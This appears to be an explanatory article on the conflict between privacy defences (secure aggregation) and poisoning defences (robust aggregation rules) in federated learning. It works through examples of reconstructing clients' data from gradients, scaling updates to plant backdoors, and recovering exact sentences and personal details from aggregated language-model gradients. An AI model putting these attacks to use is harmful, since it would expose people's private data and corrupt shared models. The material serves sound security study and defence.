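# Privacy defences and poisoning defences in federated learning: why their threat models conflict

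## What clients send, and what can go wrong at each end

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, usually called a "client", trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A central server combines the changes and starts another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold the photos people take and everything they type, including passwords. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple used it in iOS 13, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019). Clients can also be organisations, such as hospitals or banks, in which case there are usually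 between 2 and 100 of them.

Each client sends the server numbers computed from its private data, and whoever runs the server may try to reconstruct the data from them. A client can also send harmful numbers, because the server never sees the data and so cannot check the numbers against it. Researchers have developed defences against both dangers, but mostly in separate lines of work, which rest on conflicting assumptions about who can be trusted.

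### One round of training

A model is a list, w, of numbers called parameters. One small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters.

At the start of a round the server chooses some clients and sends each of them w, together with a program for training. Client i runs the program on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters, wᵢ. It sends back the difference, xᵢ = wᵢ − w. This difference is the client's update, and it has one entry for every parameter of the model. The server averages the n updates it receives and adds the average to the old model:

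w(new) = w + (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The server sends out the new model at the start of the next round. McMahan and colleagues weight each client's update by its share of the data, so if client i trained on mᵢ examples and the clients in the round hold m examples in total, its update gets weight mᵢ/m instead of 1/n. The combined result, weighted or not, is called the aggregate of the round.

Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude for training on phones. A round involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of a million or more, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Most phones that take part will probably do so only once.

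A client's update depends on how the client trains. The standard method is gradient descent. A "loss" measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and its gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The client moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. If it takes just one step, its update is −η times the gradient on its own data, where the learning rate η sets the step size. McMahan and colleagues proposed Federated Averaging, in which clients take many such steps before they report back. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

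### From the update back to the data

The simplest case already shows the problem. Take a model that consists of a single linear layer with one output, and a client that trains on one example. The model multiplies each entry of the input a by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get a prediction p. If the right answer is y and the loss is ½(p − y)², the gradient is

for the weights: (p − y) × a

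for the bias: p − y

The gradient for the weights is the prediction error times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives the input.

Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, who is 62, has a blood pressure of 140 and smokes (recorded as 1). The model predicts a risk of 0.7, and the patient did fall ill, so y is 1 and the error is −0.3. The gradient is −18.6, −42 and −0.3 for the three weights and −0.3 for the bias. Anyone who divides the first three numbers by the fourth gets 62, 140 and 1. The learning rate multiplies all four numbers equally, so it doesn't affect the result. The server also knows the model and the training program, so it can run the model on these values, get 0.7, and subtract the error to learn that the patient fell ill. Taking several steps on this patient before reporting doesn't protect the data,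 because each step adds another multiple of the same input, and the division still works unless the errors sum to zero.

Real networks have many layers. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) states the same division for a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, of any width. The server picks an output whose bias has a nonzero gradient and divides the gradient of that output's weights by the gradient of its bias. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that this works wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as the loss depends on at least one of the layer's outputs. The server recovers the input to that layer, which is the raw data only if no other kind of layer comes before it. Image networks usually begin with other kinds of layer, so for those Geiping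 and colleagues used a search instead. It starts from a trial image, computes the gradient that image would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient points in the same direction as the client's.

Clients also rarely train on one example at a time. When they train on several, the division gives a weighted mix of the inputs, where each example's weight depends on its own error, as a derivation in *ARES* (2026) shows. Two patients with errors of −0.3 and 0.1 would yield one and a half times the first record minus half the second, which matches neither patient's record. This mixing gives some protection, but a layer with many outputs supplies one mixture per output, each in different proportions. If there are more mixtures than examples, the server can narrow down the possible inputs. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover private text from the gradients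 of language models.

Mixing hardly helps when the inputs are counts of words. The weight for a word receives a gradient only when the word occurs in the client's text, so the non-zero entries of the gradient show which words the person typed. McMahan and colleagues pointed this out in a footnote to the paper that introduced the method. They also argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. This is right, but an update that contains much less than everything on a phone can still contain a great deal.

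One privacy defence is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but hides each individual update.

### One client against the average

The averaging formula also has a weakness at the other end, because it puts no limit on the size of an update. Suppose 99 honest clients each send +0.01 for a single parameter, and an attacker who controls the hundredth client wants the average to be −1. If the attacker sends −1, the average is only −0.0001. Sending −100 brings it to −0.9901. An attacker who knew what the others had sent could send −100.99 and make the average exactly −1.

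Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single malicious client can make the weighted sum of updates equal any vector U, whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server gives its clients. If the server takes a plain average over n clients, the malicious client sends n × U minus the sum of everyone else's updates. The other updates then cancel, and the average equals U.

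This recipe requires the attacker to know the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that an attacker can mostly do without this knowledge. Near the end of training, the honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so the attacker can ignore them. To replace the shared model w with its own model X, a client sends about n × (X − w). In their more general formula, the factor also depends on how far the server moves along the average, and in their experiments the factor was 100. An attacker who does not know the right factor can raise it from round to round and check the effect on its own copy of the model. If the server weights updates by the number of examples each client reports, a client can also inflate its count.

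This kind of sabotage is called poisoning. The attacker sends updates, or trains on data, chosen to damage the shared model or to plant hidden behaviour in it. Planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and a model that has one works normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, an image classifier might label cars with racing stripes as birds but get other pictures right.

If the server takes an undefended average, having many clients in a round does not protect against a lone attacker, who can multiply its update by the number of clients to offset the averaging. Avent and colleagues remark that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among phones yet have an enormous impact among a few organisations. This difference depends more on how often the attacker can take part than on how many clients are in each round. The server may pick a given phone once or never, whereas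 a hospital in a group of ten may take part in every round.

A server that inspects clients' updates can easily spot one a hundred times larger than the others. Defences against poisoning therefore start by inspecting the updates. Many replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, such as the median, which limits what a minority of malicious clients can do.

### Saying who may misbehave

Neither danger arises if no one misbehaves, so a claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model. A threat model specifies which parties may misbehave, how many of them there may be, what they may do, and which of them may collude by pooling information or coordinating their actions. It also specifies what must still hold even if they do everything the model allows.

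*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) gives a good example of a threat model in a few paragraphs. It assumes that the server is honest and that some of the n clients are malicious, but fewer than half, since a malicious majority could itself define what normal looks like. The malicious clients may coordinate and may know the current model. The defence must preserve the model's accuracy on its main task. The paper also lists what it leaves out, including backdoors, attacks on privacy and any takeover of the server, which is just as useful because a reader worried about backdoors can see that the method isn't claimed to stop them.

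A server that sees only the sum of ten clients' updates may learn little about any one of them. But if nine of the clients collude with the server by telling it what they sent, it can subtract their updates from the sum to get the tenth.

The literature distinguishes three kinds of behaviour by a party. An honest party follows the protocol and does not try to learn more than it should. The server in *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) is honest. It averages faithfully, sends out correct models and does not try to breach the clients' privacy. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026), Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon treat banks and hospitals as honest clients, arguing that they are subject to privacy regulations and have little incentive to cheat.

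An honest-but-curious party, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol but tries to learn from the messages it sees. Geiping and colleagues assume a server of this kind, which may store each client's updates and analyse them separately but may not alter the model's design or send out false parameters. Such a server looks the same as an honest one from the outside. Clients can be curious too. In *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, the attacker is a client that reconstructs other clients' data using a generative network built around the shared model.

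A malicious party, called Byzantine in older work, may depart from the protocol in any way. The malicious server in *No More Guessing* (2026) changes the parameters it sends out so that it can recover the clients' data from their updates, and the clients use those parameters without checking them. The malicious client in Bagdasaryan and colleagues is a smartphone infected with malware. Its attacker controls the data, the training and the update the phone sends, and can change tactics from one round to the next, but does not control the other clients or how the server combines updates. A client that follows every step of the protocol correctly but sends a false update also counts as malicious.

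Research on privacy and research on poisoning have each settled on a standard threat model. On the privacy side, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) assumed that all clients follow the protocol and, in its basic case, that the server is honest but curious. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, offered secure aggregation as protection against honest-but-curious attackers with access to the server's memory. Saengtong and colleagues still call an honest-but-curious server with honest clients the standard assumption for federated learning on encrypted updates. On the poisoning side, Blanchard and colleagues assume in a footnote that the server is reliable, and Shome and Eiers describe an honest server with malicious clients as the standard setting for testing robust aggregation rules.

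*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) compares the two sets of assumptions. It describes the clients in privacy work as honest-but-curious, while Saengtong and colleagues describe them as honest. Under both descriptions, the clients follow the protocol.

| | Server | Clients | Collusion | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy defences | Honest-but-curious | All follow the protocol | None, or the server with some clients | The server learns no single client's update |
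| Poisoning defences | Honest, and free to inspect every update | Some are malicious, usually fewer than half | Malicious clients may coordinate | The shared model still learns its task; some defences also aim to keep out backdoors |

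## The honest-but-curious server and the hiding of updates

An honest-but-curious server needs only the total of the updates to compute their average, and secure aggregation gives it only that total. The idea is older than federated learning. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) traces the term to wireless sensor networks and then to smart electricity meters.

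*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the protocol that TU Berlin's *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* calls canonical. The protocol is designed for phones, which have limited bandwidth, cannot contact one another directly and often drop out mid-round.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold the updates 5, 7 and 9. The protocol treats every entry of an update alike, so one number per client is enough to show how it works. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so results outside the range 0 to 99 wrap round. For example, 103 becomes 3 and −11 becomes 89.

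Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which the server does not know. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 30, clients 1 and 3 on 41, and clients 2 and 3 on 12. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask to its update and the other client subtracts it:

client 1 sends 5 + 30 + 41 = 76

client 2 sends 7 − 30 + 12 = −11, which becomes 89

client 3 sends 9 − 41 − 12 = −44, which becomes 56

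The server adds 76, 89 and 56 and gets 221, which becomes 21. This equals 5 + 7 + 9, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The server learns nothing from the three messages beyond this total. The updates could just as well have been 1, 2 and 18, since masks of 0, 75 and 87 would then have produced the same messages. For any three updates that add up to 21, exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of masks lead to 76, 89 and 56. Because the clients pick their masks at random, the messages give the server no reason to favour one such set of updates over another. The wrap-around is essential, because with ordinary addition an unusually large message would suggest a large update.

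If client 3 colludes with the server, it can hand over its masks. The server then removes 41 from client 1's message and 12 from client 2's, which leaves 35 and 77. The mask of 30 still hides each update. The server learns that the two updates add up to 12, but it could have worked that out by subtracting client 3's update from the total.

Real updates are fractions, so clients first convert them to whole numbers by rounding, and the server converts the total back, as *DisAgg* (2026) describes. The modulus must exceed the largest possible total. With a modulus of 100, for example, the server could not distinguish a total of 21 from one of 121.

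A mask for a real update also has to be as long as the update, and sending a separate one to every other client would take far too much bandwidth. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each pair of clients agree on a short random seed, which both stretch into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator. No efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness. The clients agree on seeds using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each client keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Any two clients can then compute the same number by each combining their own secret key with the other's public key. The server passes the public keys along but cannot compute that number from them.

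### When a client disappears

Suppose client 3's phone loses its connection after the clients have agreed on masks but before it sends its 56. The server adds the other two masked updates, 76 and 89, and gets 65 modulo 100, although the updates themselves add up to 12. The extra 53 is the sum of two masks, 41 and 12, which client 3's value would have cancelled. The server could request these masks from clients 1 and 2, but in a large round some of the clients it contacts would drop out too, and it would then have to request the masks they shared with the remaining clients.

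The remedy is secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. The protocol uses Shamir's method, which makes the secret the value of a curve at x = 0. Suppose a client wants any two of three parties to be able to recover the secret 20. It picks a random slope, say 33, and computes points on the line 20 + 33x, this time modulo 101 because the method needs a prime. The first party gets the value at x = 1, which is 53, the second gets 86 and the third gets 18. Two points determine the line, so any two parties can compute its value at x = 0, which is 20. One party alone learns nothing, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that party's point. To require t parties instead of two, the client uses a curve of degree t − 1.

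In the protocol, each client shares its secret key in this way with all the others before anyone sends an update. The server relays the shares, so the client encrypts each one for its recipient. When a client drops out, the server collects t shares from the remaining clients, rebuilds the key, recomputes the missing client's masks and removes them from the total.

This creates a new danger, because client 3 may only have been slow. If its 56 arrives after the server has rebuilt the client's key, the server can add back 41 and 12 and recover the update, 9. A malicious server could do the same on purpose by pretending that client 3 had dropped out.

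Bonawitz and colleagues close this gap with a second mask. Each client also adds a random number, called a self-mask, and shares the self-mask's seed among the other clients, as it did with its key. For each client, the server must then ask the survivors for either shares of the key, if the client dropped out, or shares of the self-mask's seed, if the client's message arrived. An honest client never gives out both kinds of share for the same client.

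With self-masks of 17, 60 and 8, the messages in the example become 93, 49 and 64. If all three arrive, they add up to 6 after wrapping round, and subtracting the self-masks gives 21. If client 3's message is missing, the server adds 93 and 49, subtracts 17 and 60, and removes the leftover 53 to get 12. If the 64 then arrives late, the server can remove the masks client 3 shares with the other two clients, but this gives 17, which is 9 plus a self-mask the server does not know.

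The protocol increases bandwidth only moderately. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts mostly add work for the server, which has to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining client. In a simulation with 500 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server computed for 2 seconds when no clients dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did.

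### What the proofs guarantee

For the honest-but-curious version, Bonawitz and colleagues consider a group made up of the server and fewer than t clients, all of whom follow the protocol but pool everything they see. They prove that an efficient algorithm, given only the group's own inputs and the sum of the other clients' inputs, could forge a record of everything the group sees that no efficient test can tell from the real one. The group therefore cannot learn anything from the messages that it could not have worked out from its own inputs and that sum. If fewer than t clients send in their masked updates, the group learns nothing about the other clients' inputs.

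The word "efficient" is needed because the proof assumes that Diffie–Hellman and the pseudorandom generator are hard to break. The truly random masks in the small example above hide updates even from a server with unlimited computing power, but masks stretched from seeds do not, so TU Berlin's description of the guarantee as information-theoretic does not apply to them. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) achieves this stronger guarantee by splitting the updates themselves into shares. Any two sets of updates with the same sum then look identical to the server, even if it colludes with a limited number of clients.

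Bonawitz and colleagues also give a version of their protocol for an active adversary, in which the server and the clients that collude with it may send false messages or none at all. Since the clients encrypt and authenticate what they send each other, the server's main remaining attack is to lie about who has dropped out. It could tell some clients that client 3 has dropped out and others that client 3 is still present, and so collect both kinds of share for client 3.

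An extra round prevents this. Each client signs the list of survivors that the server sent it, and releases its shares only after seeing at least t signatures on that list. Only corrupted clients would sign two different lists, so n clients, of whom c are corrupted, can produce at most n + c signatures across two lists. Two conflicting lists would need 2t signatures, so the deception fails whenever 2t is greater than n + c. With 100 clients, 33 of them corrupted, the smallest threshold that works is 67. The sum that the server learns then contains the updates of at least t − c honest clients, here 34.

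This version needs a trustworthy register of the clients' keys. Without one, the server could invent all of a client's partners, receive every share of the client's secrets and unmask its update. The proof also treats a hash function as perfectly random, a common idealisation in cryptography. It covers only the aggregation step, and a later section discusses the separate problem of a server that tampers with the model it sends out.

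### Which clients have to be honest

Secure aggregation hides the other clients' updates even when up to t − 1 clients collude with the server. In the honest-but-curious version, the colluding clients may pass everything they know to the server, and in the active version they may also break any rule of the protocol. People often describe secure aggregation as a defence that "assumes honest clients", which is wrong for privacy.

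Both proofs also hold for every choice of inputs. The protocol starts after a client already has an update, and none of its steps depends on where that update came from. A client can therefore correctly mask a poisoned update, which may ruin the model but doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

Secure aggregation does assume that clients submit true inputs, but it needs this only for the total to be useful. Suppose client 3 in the first example replaces its 9 with 60. After masking it sends 7, and the server recovers 72 instead of 21. The server has no more reason to suspect 7 than the original 56, because either number could come from any update. The masks therefore hide a poisoned update as well as they hide an honest one.

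Bonawitz and colleagues stated that they proved "only" the privacy of honest clients' inputs. They expected the server to notice an obviously malformed total and repeat the round with other clients, but conceded that a client could, for example, double its real values undetected. They considered having each client prove in zero knowledge that its input lay in the correct range, without revealing anything else about it. With the best techniques they knew of in 2017, a single such proof would have used more resources than the entire protocol.

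Malicious clients can also prevent the server from getting any sum, for instance by sending malformed messages that make others abort. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats privacy and robustness as separate properties. It defines a protocol as robust if a server that follows the rules always obtains a sum, whatever the malicious clients do. A robust protocol can still include bad inputs in the sum, so *Armadillo* also checks that each input lies within set limits. A malicious client can still misreport its update within those limits.

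*Distributed HDMM* (2025) notes that single-server protocols usually cannot guarantee a correct output if the server is corrupted, because the server alone produces the final value and can announce any number. The clients' inputs stay confidential even then. The paper describes this as a good match for practice, where a large company typically runs the server and collects statistics from its customers.

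### What the sum still reveals

A guarantee that the server learns only the sum is useful only if the sum itself is harmless. Researchers at TU Berlin warn that it does not mean the server learns nothing about a client, because each update leaves some trace in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text messages, where the server may learn that somebody in the round typed a particular word, but not who. This protects the person well if the word is ordinary, but much less if it is a surname or a telephone number, which may identify them by itself.

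A result computed from many people's data can also reveal who took part. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) considers institutions that use secure aggregation to find common patterns in donors' immune cells. The released patterns tend to fit the donors' data slightly better than other people's. Someone who already has a person's data can measure the fit and guess whether that person was a donor. Secure aggregation hides the messages used to compute the patterns, but it does not limit this inference.

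Bonawitz and colleagues prove that, whatever the threshold, a group of clients acting without the server learns nothing about the other clients' inputs from the protocol. In federated learning, however, clients also receive each new model, which is computed from the sum of the updates. Cryptographic defences therefore do not directly protect against a curious client, as *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) notes.

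### Recovering sentences from the aggregate

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single curious client can extract from the aggregated update. Their attacker takes part in the joint training of a language model and follows all the rules. It compares the old model with the new one to get the round's average gradient, then removes its own contribution, which leaves the average gradient of everyone else's text. Secure aggregation cannot stop this attack, because the attacker never needs an individual update. A curious server that recovers the sum could attempt the same attack.

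The attack works because anyone who has the model can compute the gradient that a given sentence would produce. The attacker uses clues in the average gradient to assemble plausible sentences, then checks whether each sentence's gradient is part of that average. When one is, the attacker subtracts it, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. In one test with 128 sentences from film reviews, the first pass recovered 51 and later passes recovered another 49.

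Earlier attacks on text were limited by the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word). The best known, DAGER, tests whether a token's representation fits into the space that the gradient spans. Once the gradient mixes about as many tokens as the hidden dimension, it spans the whole space, and the test can no longer rule any token out. Shrikanth and colleagues tried their method on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, which have hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. From aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, they recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, while existing attacks recovered none. From one aggregate of 128 sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron, they recovered names, telephone numbers and a postal address.

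The attack also takes little compute. For the two Pythia models and aggregates of 1,024 tokens, it recovered at least 84.4% of the sentences in 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

Larger aggregates do offer protection. On Pythia-160M, the share recovered fell to just over 40% with 512 very short sentences and approached zero as the aggregates grew towards the maximum of 65,536 tokens. The number of clients mattered little in itself. The attacker recovered 43.2% when 64 clients contributed eight sentences each and 40.8% when four clients contributed 128 each. A round with thousands of phones, each training on a lot of text, is therefore far too large for the attack to work, but one in which a few hospitals or law firms send updates based on small batches is well within its range.

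The full attack also needs a model in which two main parts of each layer run in parallel, as in Pythia and GPT-J. On GPT-2, where they run in sequence, a reduced version recovered only 38 of about 2,200 sentences, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. Even on Pythia, with longer texts of up to 96 tokens, only two thirds of the texts the attack accepted were correct.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) studies a curious server that sees an "aggregated gradient", meaning the average over one client's batch of examples. Secure aggregation would hide this average, but the results are still relevant to sums over clients, because for a single training step the average gradient of 16 examples is the same whether one client holds all of them or 16 clients hold one each. The method generates candidate sentences and searches for a small set whose gradients together account for the observed one.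 With batches of 16 long film reviews on GPT-J-6B, it scored 76.4 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, against 31.6 for DAGER, and it still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

Overlap is a more lenient measure than exact recovery. When Shrikanth and colleagues rebuilt SOMP and ran it on their own aggregates, it recovered no sentences exactly. But a half-correct medical note may still reveal the diagnosis, so counting only exact matches can understate the leak.

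Clipping, which scales an update down if it exceeds a set length, made no difference to the November attack. The attacker still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. This is expected, because clipping the aggregate changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, and the attack estimates the size itself. Adding random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. Recovery also fell to zero when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average before applying it to the model. They caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

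The same caution applies to noise, because an amount that defeats one attack need not defeat another. In Li and Li's exploratory test on single examples, the overlap score fell from 78.1 to 9.6 as they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.00001 to 0.0005. But Kalikman and colleagues' attack, which also uses one client's gradient, still scored above 70 at 0.001, a level that reduced DAGER's score to almost nothing. The two tests used different models, so their noise levels are not directly comparable. Differential privacy, covered in a later section, instead ties the amount of noise to a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn about one participant, and *DisAgg* recommends combining it with secure aggregation for this reason.

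## The malicious client and the server that inspects updates

Secure aggregation does not limit what a malicious client sends. TU Berlin's *The Byzantine Threat Model* also counts clients with faulty hardware as malicious, because a broken phone may send the same nonsense as an attacker's.

Attackers differ in how much of a client they control. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for example by swapping labels, and the client's ordinary software computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains that this gives the attacker much more freedom. For example, if part of a model computes max(x, y), the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. No false data can raise that gradient to 500, but an attacker who writes the update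 can enter 500.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to stop training, so they send updates so large or so badly directed that the model never converges and the organisers eventually give up. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates this kind of disruption from attacks by clients that imitate honest ones.

Other attackers want to lower the model's accuracy only a little, which can do more harm because it is hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy without interference but stays between 78% and 82% under attack. The company training the model has no reliable benchmark for its own task, so it assumes the lower accuracy is the best it can get, which would benefit a competitor.

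The third aim is to plant a backdoor. Some backdoors respond to a feature that occurs naturally in the input, such as the racing stripes in the earlier example. Others require the attacker to add a trigger to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels.

### Five updates, one of them 50

Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for a single parameter. The mean is 54 / 5 = 10.8, more than nine times what any honest client sent.

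The median is the middle value after sorting, here 1.0. It would still be 1.0 even if the attacker had sent 50 million. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median equals an honest value or lies between two of them.

The trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values and averages the remaining n − 2k. With k = 1, the server drops 50 and the honest value 0.9, and gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3 = 1.03. The value of k must be at least f, the number of malicious clients, and less than n/2.

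For real updates, the server applies either rule to each parameter separately, so it needs to compare every entry of every update. The result may combine entries from many clients.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and keeps one of them. It gives each update a score:

s(i) = the sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server keeps the update with the lowest score. With five clients and f = 1, each client's score uses only its two nearest neighbours. Each client that sent 1.0 has one neighbour at distance 0 and another at distance 0.1, so it scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01. The clients that sent 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 and the attacker scores about 4,792, so Krum returns 1.0.

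Two attackers working together can defeat a server that chooses the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose the first attacker's update has pulled the mean of the five clients to 10.8, and a sixth client joins and sends 10.8. The mean stays at 10.8, and the update nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances. The server would therefore choose 10.8, although the honest clients are all close to 1. Krum ignores distant updates, so it would still choose 1.0.

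Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, so tolerating one malicious client requires at least four honest ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raised the limit to any f below n/2 by leaving the f farthest updates out of the score instead of f + 1, but the guarantee is weak close to that limit. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between the adapted rule's output and the honest average is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest updates' average squared distance from that average. With 100 clients, the factor is 6.75 for 10 malicious clients and 153 for 49.

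Keeping a single update also discards useful information. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, 1,000 clients with differing data trained a model to classify small photographs. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum, which keeps one update, reached only 46.9%, while Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's criterion, reached 86.2%. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum for this reason, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues published the first proof that it is robust only in 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

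Both versions need the distance between every pair of updates. For a round of 5,000 phones, that is about 12.5 million distances, each computed over all the parameters.

### Clipping and trusted data

Norm clipping needs much less. The server sets a maximum length τ and shrinks any update that exceeds it:

clipped x = x × min(1, τ / ‖x‖)

The server then averages the clipped updates as usual. With τ = 1.2, the 50 becomes 1.2 and the mean is 1.04. If the attacker sends −50 instead, it becomes −1.2 and the mean falls to 0.56. Clipping limits the size of an update but leaves its direction unchanged. If f of the n clients are malicious, their combined contribution to the average can have a length of up to fτ/n. This limit grows steadily with f, so there is no threshold below which clipping is safe or above which it suddenly fails.

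The server needs only the length of each update to decide how much to shrink it. A client can prove that its update is short enough without revealing the update itself, as a later section explains.

The rules so far compare clients with one another or with a fixed limit. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, instead give the server a small, clean dataset of its own, often only about 100 examples. They call it the root dataset. For a keyboard, the company could have its employees type the text. In every round the server trains on this data like a client and gets its own update, x₀. It then gives each client a trust score, based on the angle between the client's update and its own:

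cᵢ = (xᵢ · x₀) / (‖xᵢ‖ × ‖x₀‖)

trust score = cᵢ if cᵢ is positive, otherwise 0

The number cᵢ is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server rescales every client's update to the length of x₀ and averages the results, weighted by the trust scores.

Suppose x₀ is (1, 0) and three clients send (2, 0), (3, 4) and (−5, 0). Their trust scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the third client has no influence. After rescaling, the first two updates are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their weighted average is (0.85, 0.3).

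Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the final error that holds for any number of malicious clients and shrinks as the root dataset grows. They assume that the root data and the clients' data come from the same distribution, and that the loss has a single, well-shaped minimum, which neural network losses generally lack.

| Rule | What the server needs to know | Malicious clients tolerated | Result for 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 |
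|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Only the sum | None | 10.8 |
| Median | Every entry of every update | Fewer than half | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Every entry of every update | Up to k, which must be below n/2 | 1.03 with k = 1 |
| Krum | The distance between every two updates, then the chosen update | f, if 2f + 2 is less than n | 1.0 |
| Norm clipping | The length of each update, then the sum of the clipped updates | No fixed limit; the possible harm grows with their share | 1.04 with τ = 1.2 |
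| FLTrust | Each update's length and its angle to an update from trusted data, then the weighted sum | No fixed limit; up to 60% in tests | 1.0 if the server's own update is 1.0 |

### Nobody checks the filter

In their standard form, all these rules let the server read every update in full, even when they use only the updates' lengths or the distances between them. A curious server needs this same access to reconstruct clients' data. TU Berlin therefore lists the privacy guarantee of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean as "None". Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not compromise the server and that the server has full access to all the updates.

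The clients also have to trust the server to filter fairly. A client knows its own update and receives the new model, but it never sees the other clients' updates, so it cannot recompute the median. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and the company that runs the server wants to exclude one of them. The company can discard that hospital's update in every round and claim that it was an outlier.

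Blanchard and colleagues suggest that running copies of the server on several machines could guard against the failure of one. This would also help against a dishonest copy, but it would make the privacy problem worse because every copy would see every update.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

The trimmed mean and Krum also require the server to guess how many clients are malicious. If two of the five clients send 50 and the server trims only one value from each end, it averages 1.0, 1.0 and 50 to get 17.3.

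Guessing too high is safer but costs accuracy. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, consider rules that withstand g malicious clients when there are really f, with g at least as large as f. They measure the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates vary. In the worst case this error is at least

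g / (n − f − g)

When 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the bound is 0.125 if the server's estimate of the number of malicious clients is correct, 0.5 if the estimate is 30 and 1 if it is 45.

The extra error comes from honest clients that differ from the rest. Suppose a rule withstands 30 malicious clients out of 100, and 70 clients send exactly the same update. The other 30 may all be attackers, so the rule has to return the update of the 70, even if the 30 are honest hospitals that treat a different kind of patient. Chen, Zhang and Huang use a case like this to prove that when honest clients' data differ, on some problems no such rule reaches the best model for all the honest clients, however long training runs.

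This matters because clients' data nearly always differ, which is one of the main reasons to train together. A hospital that sees a rare disease has the most to teach the others, but its update is also the most likely to look like an attack.

### Can a filter recognise harm?

Raynal and Troncoso argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) that better tuning cannot solve this problem. They distinguish two kinds of filter. Some, such as Krum and length limits, measure an update's distance from a reference, while others test how the update changes the model's errors.

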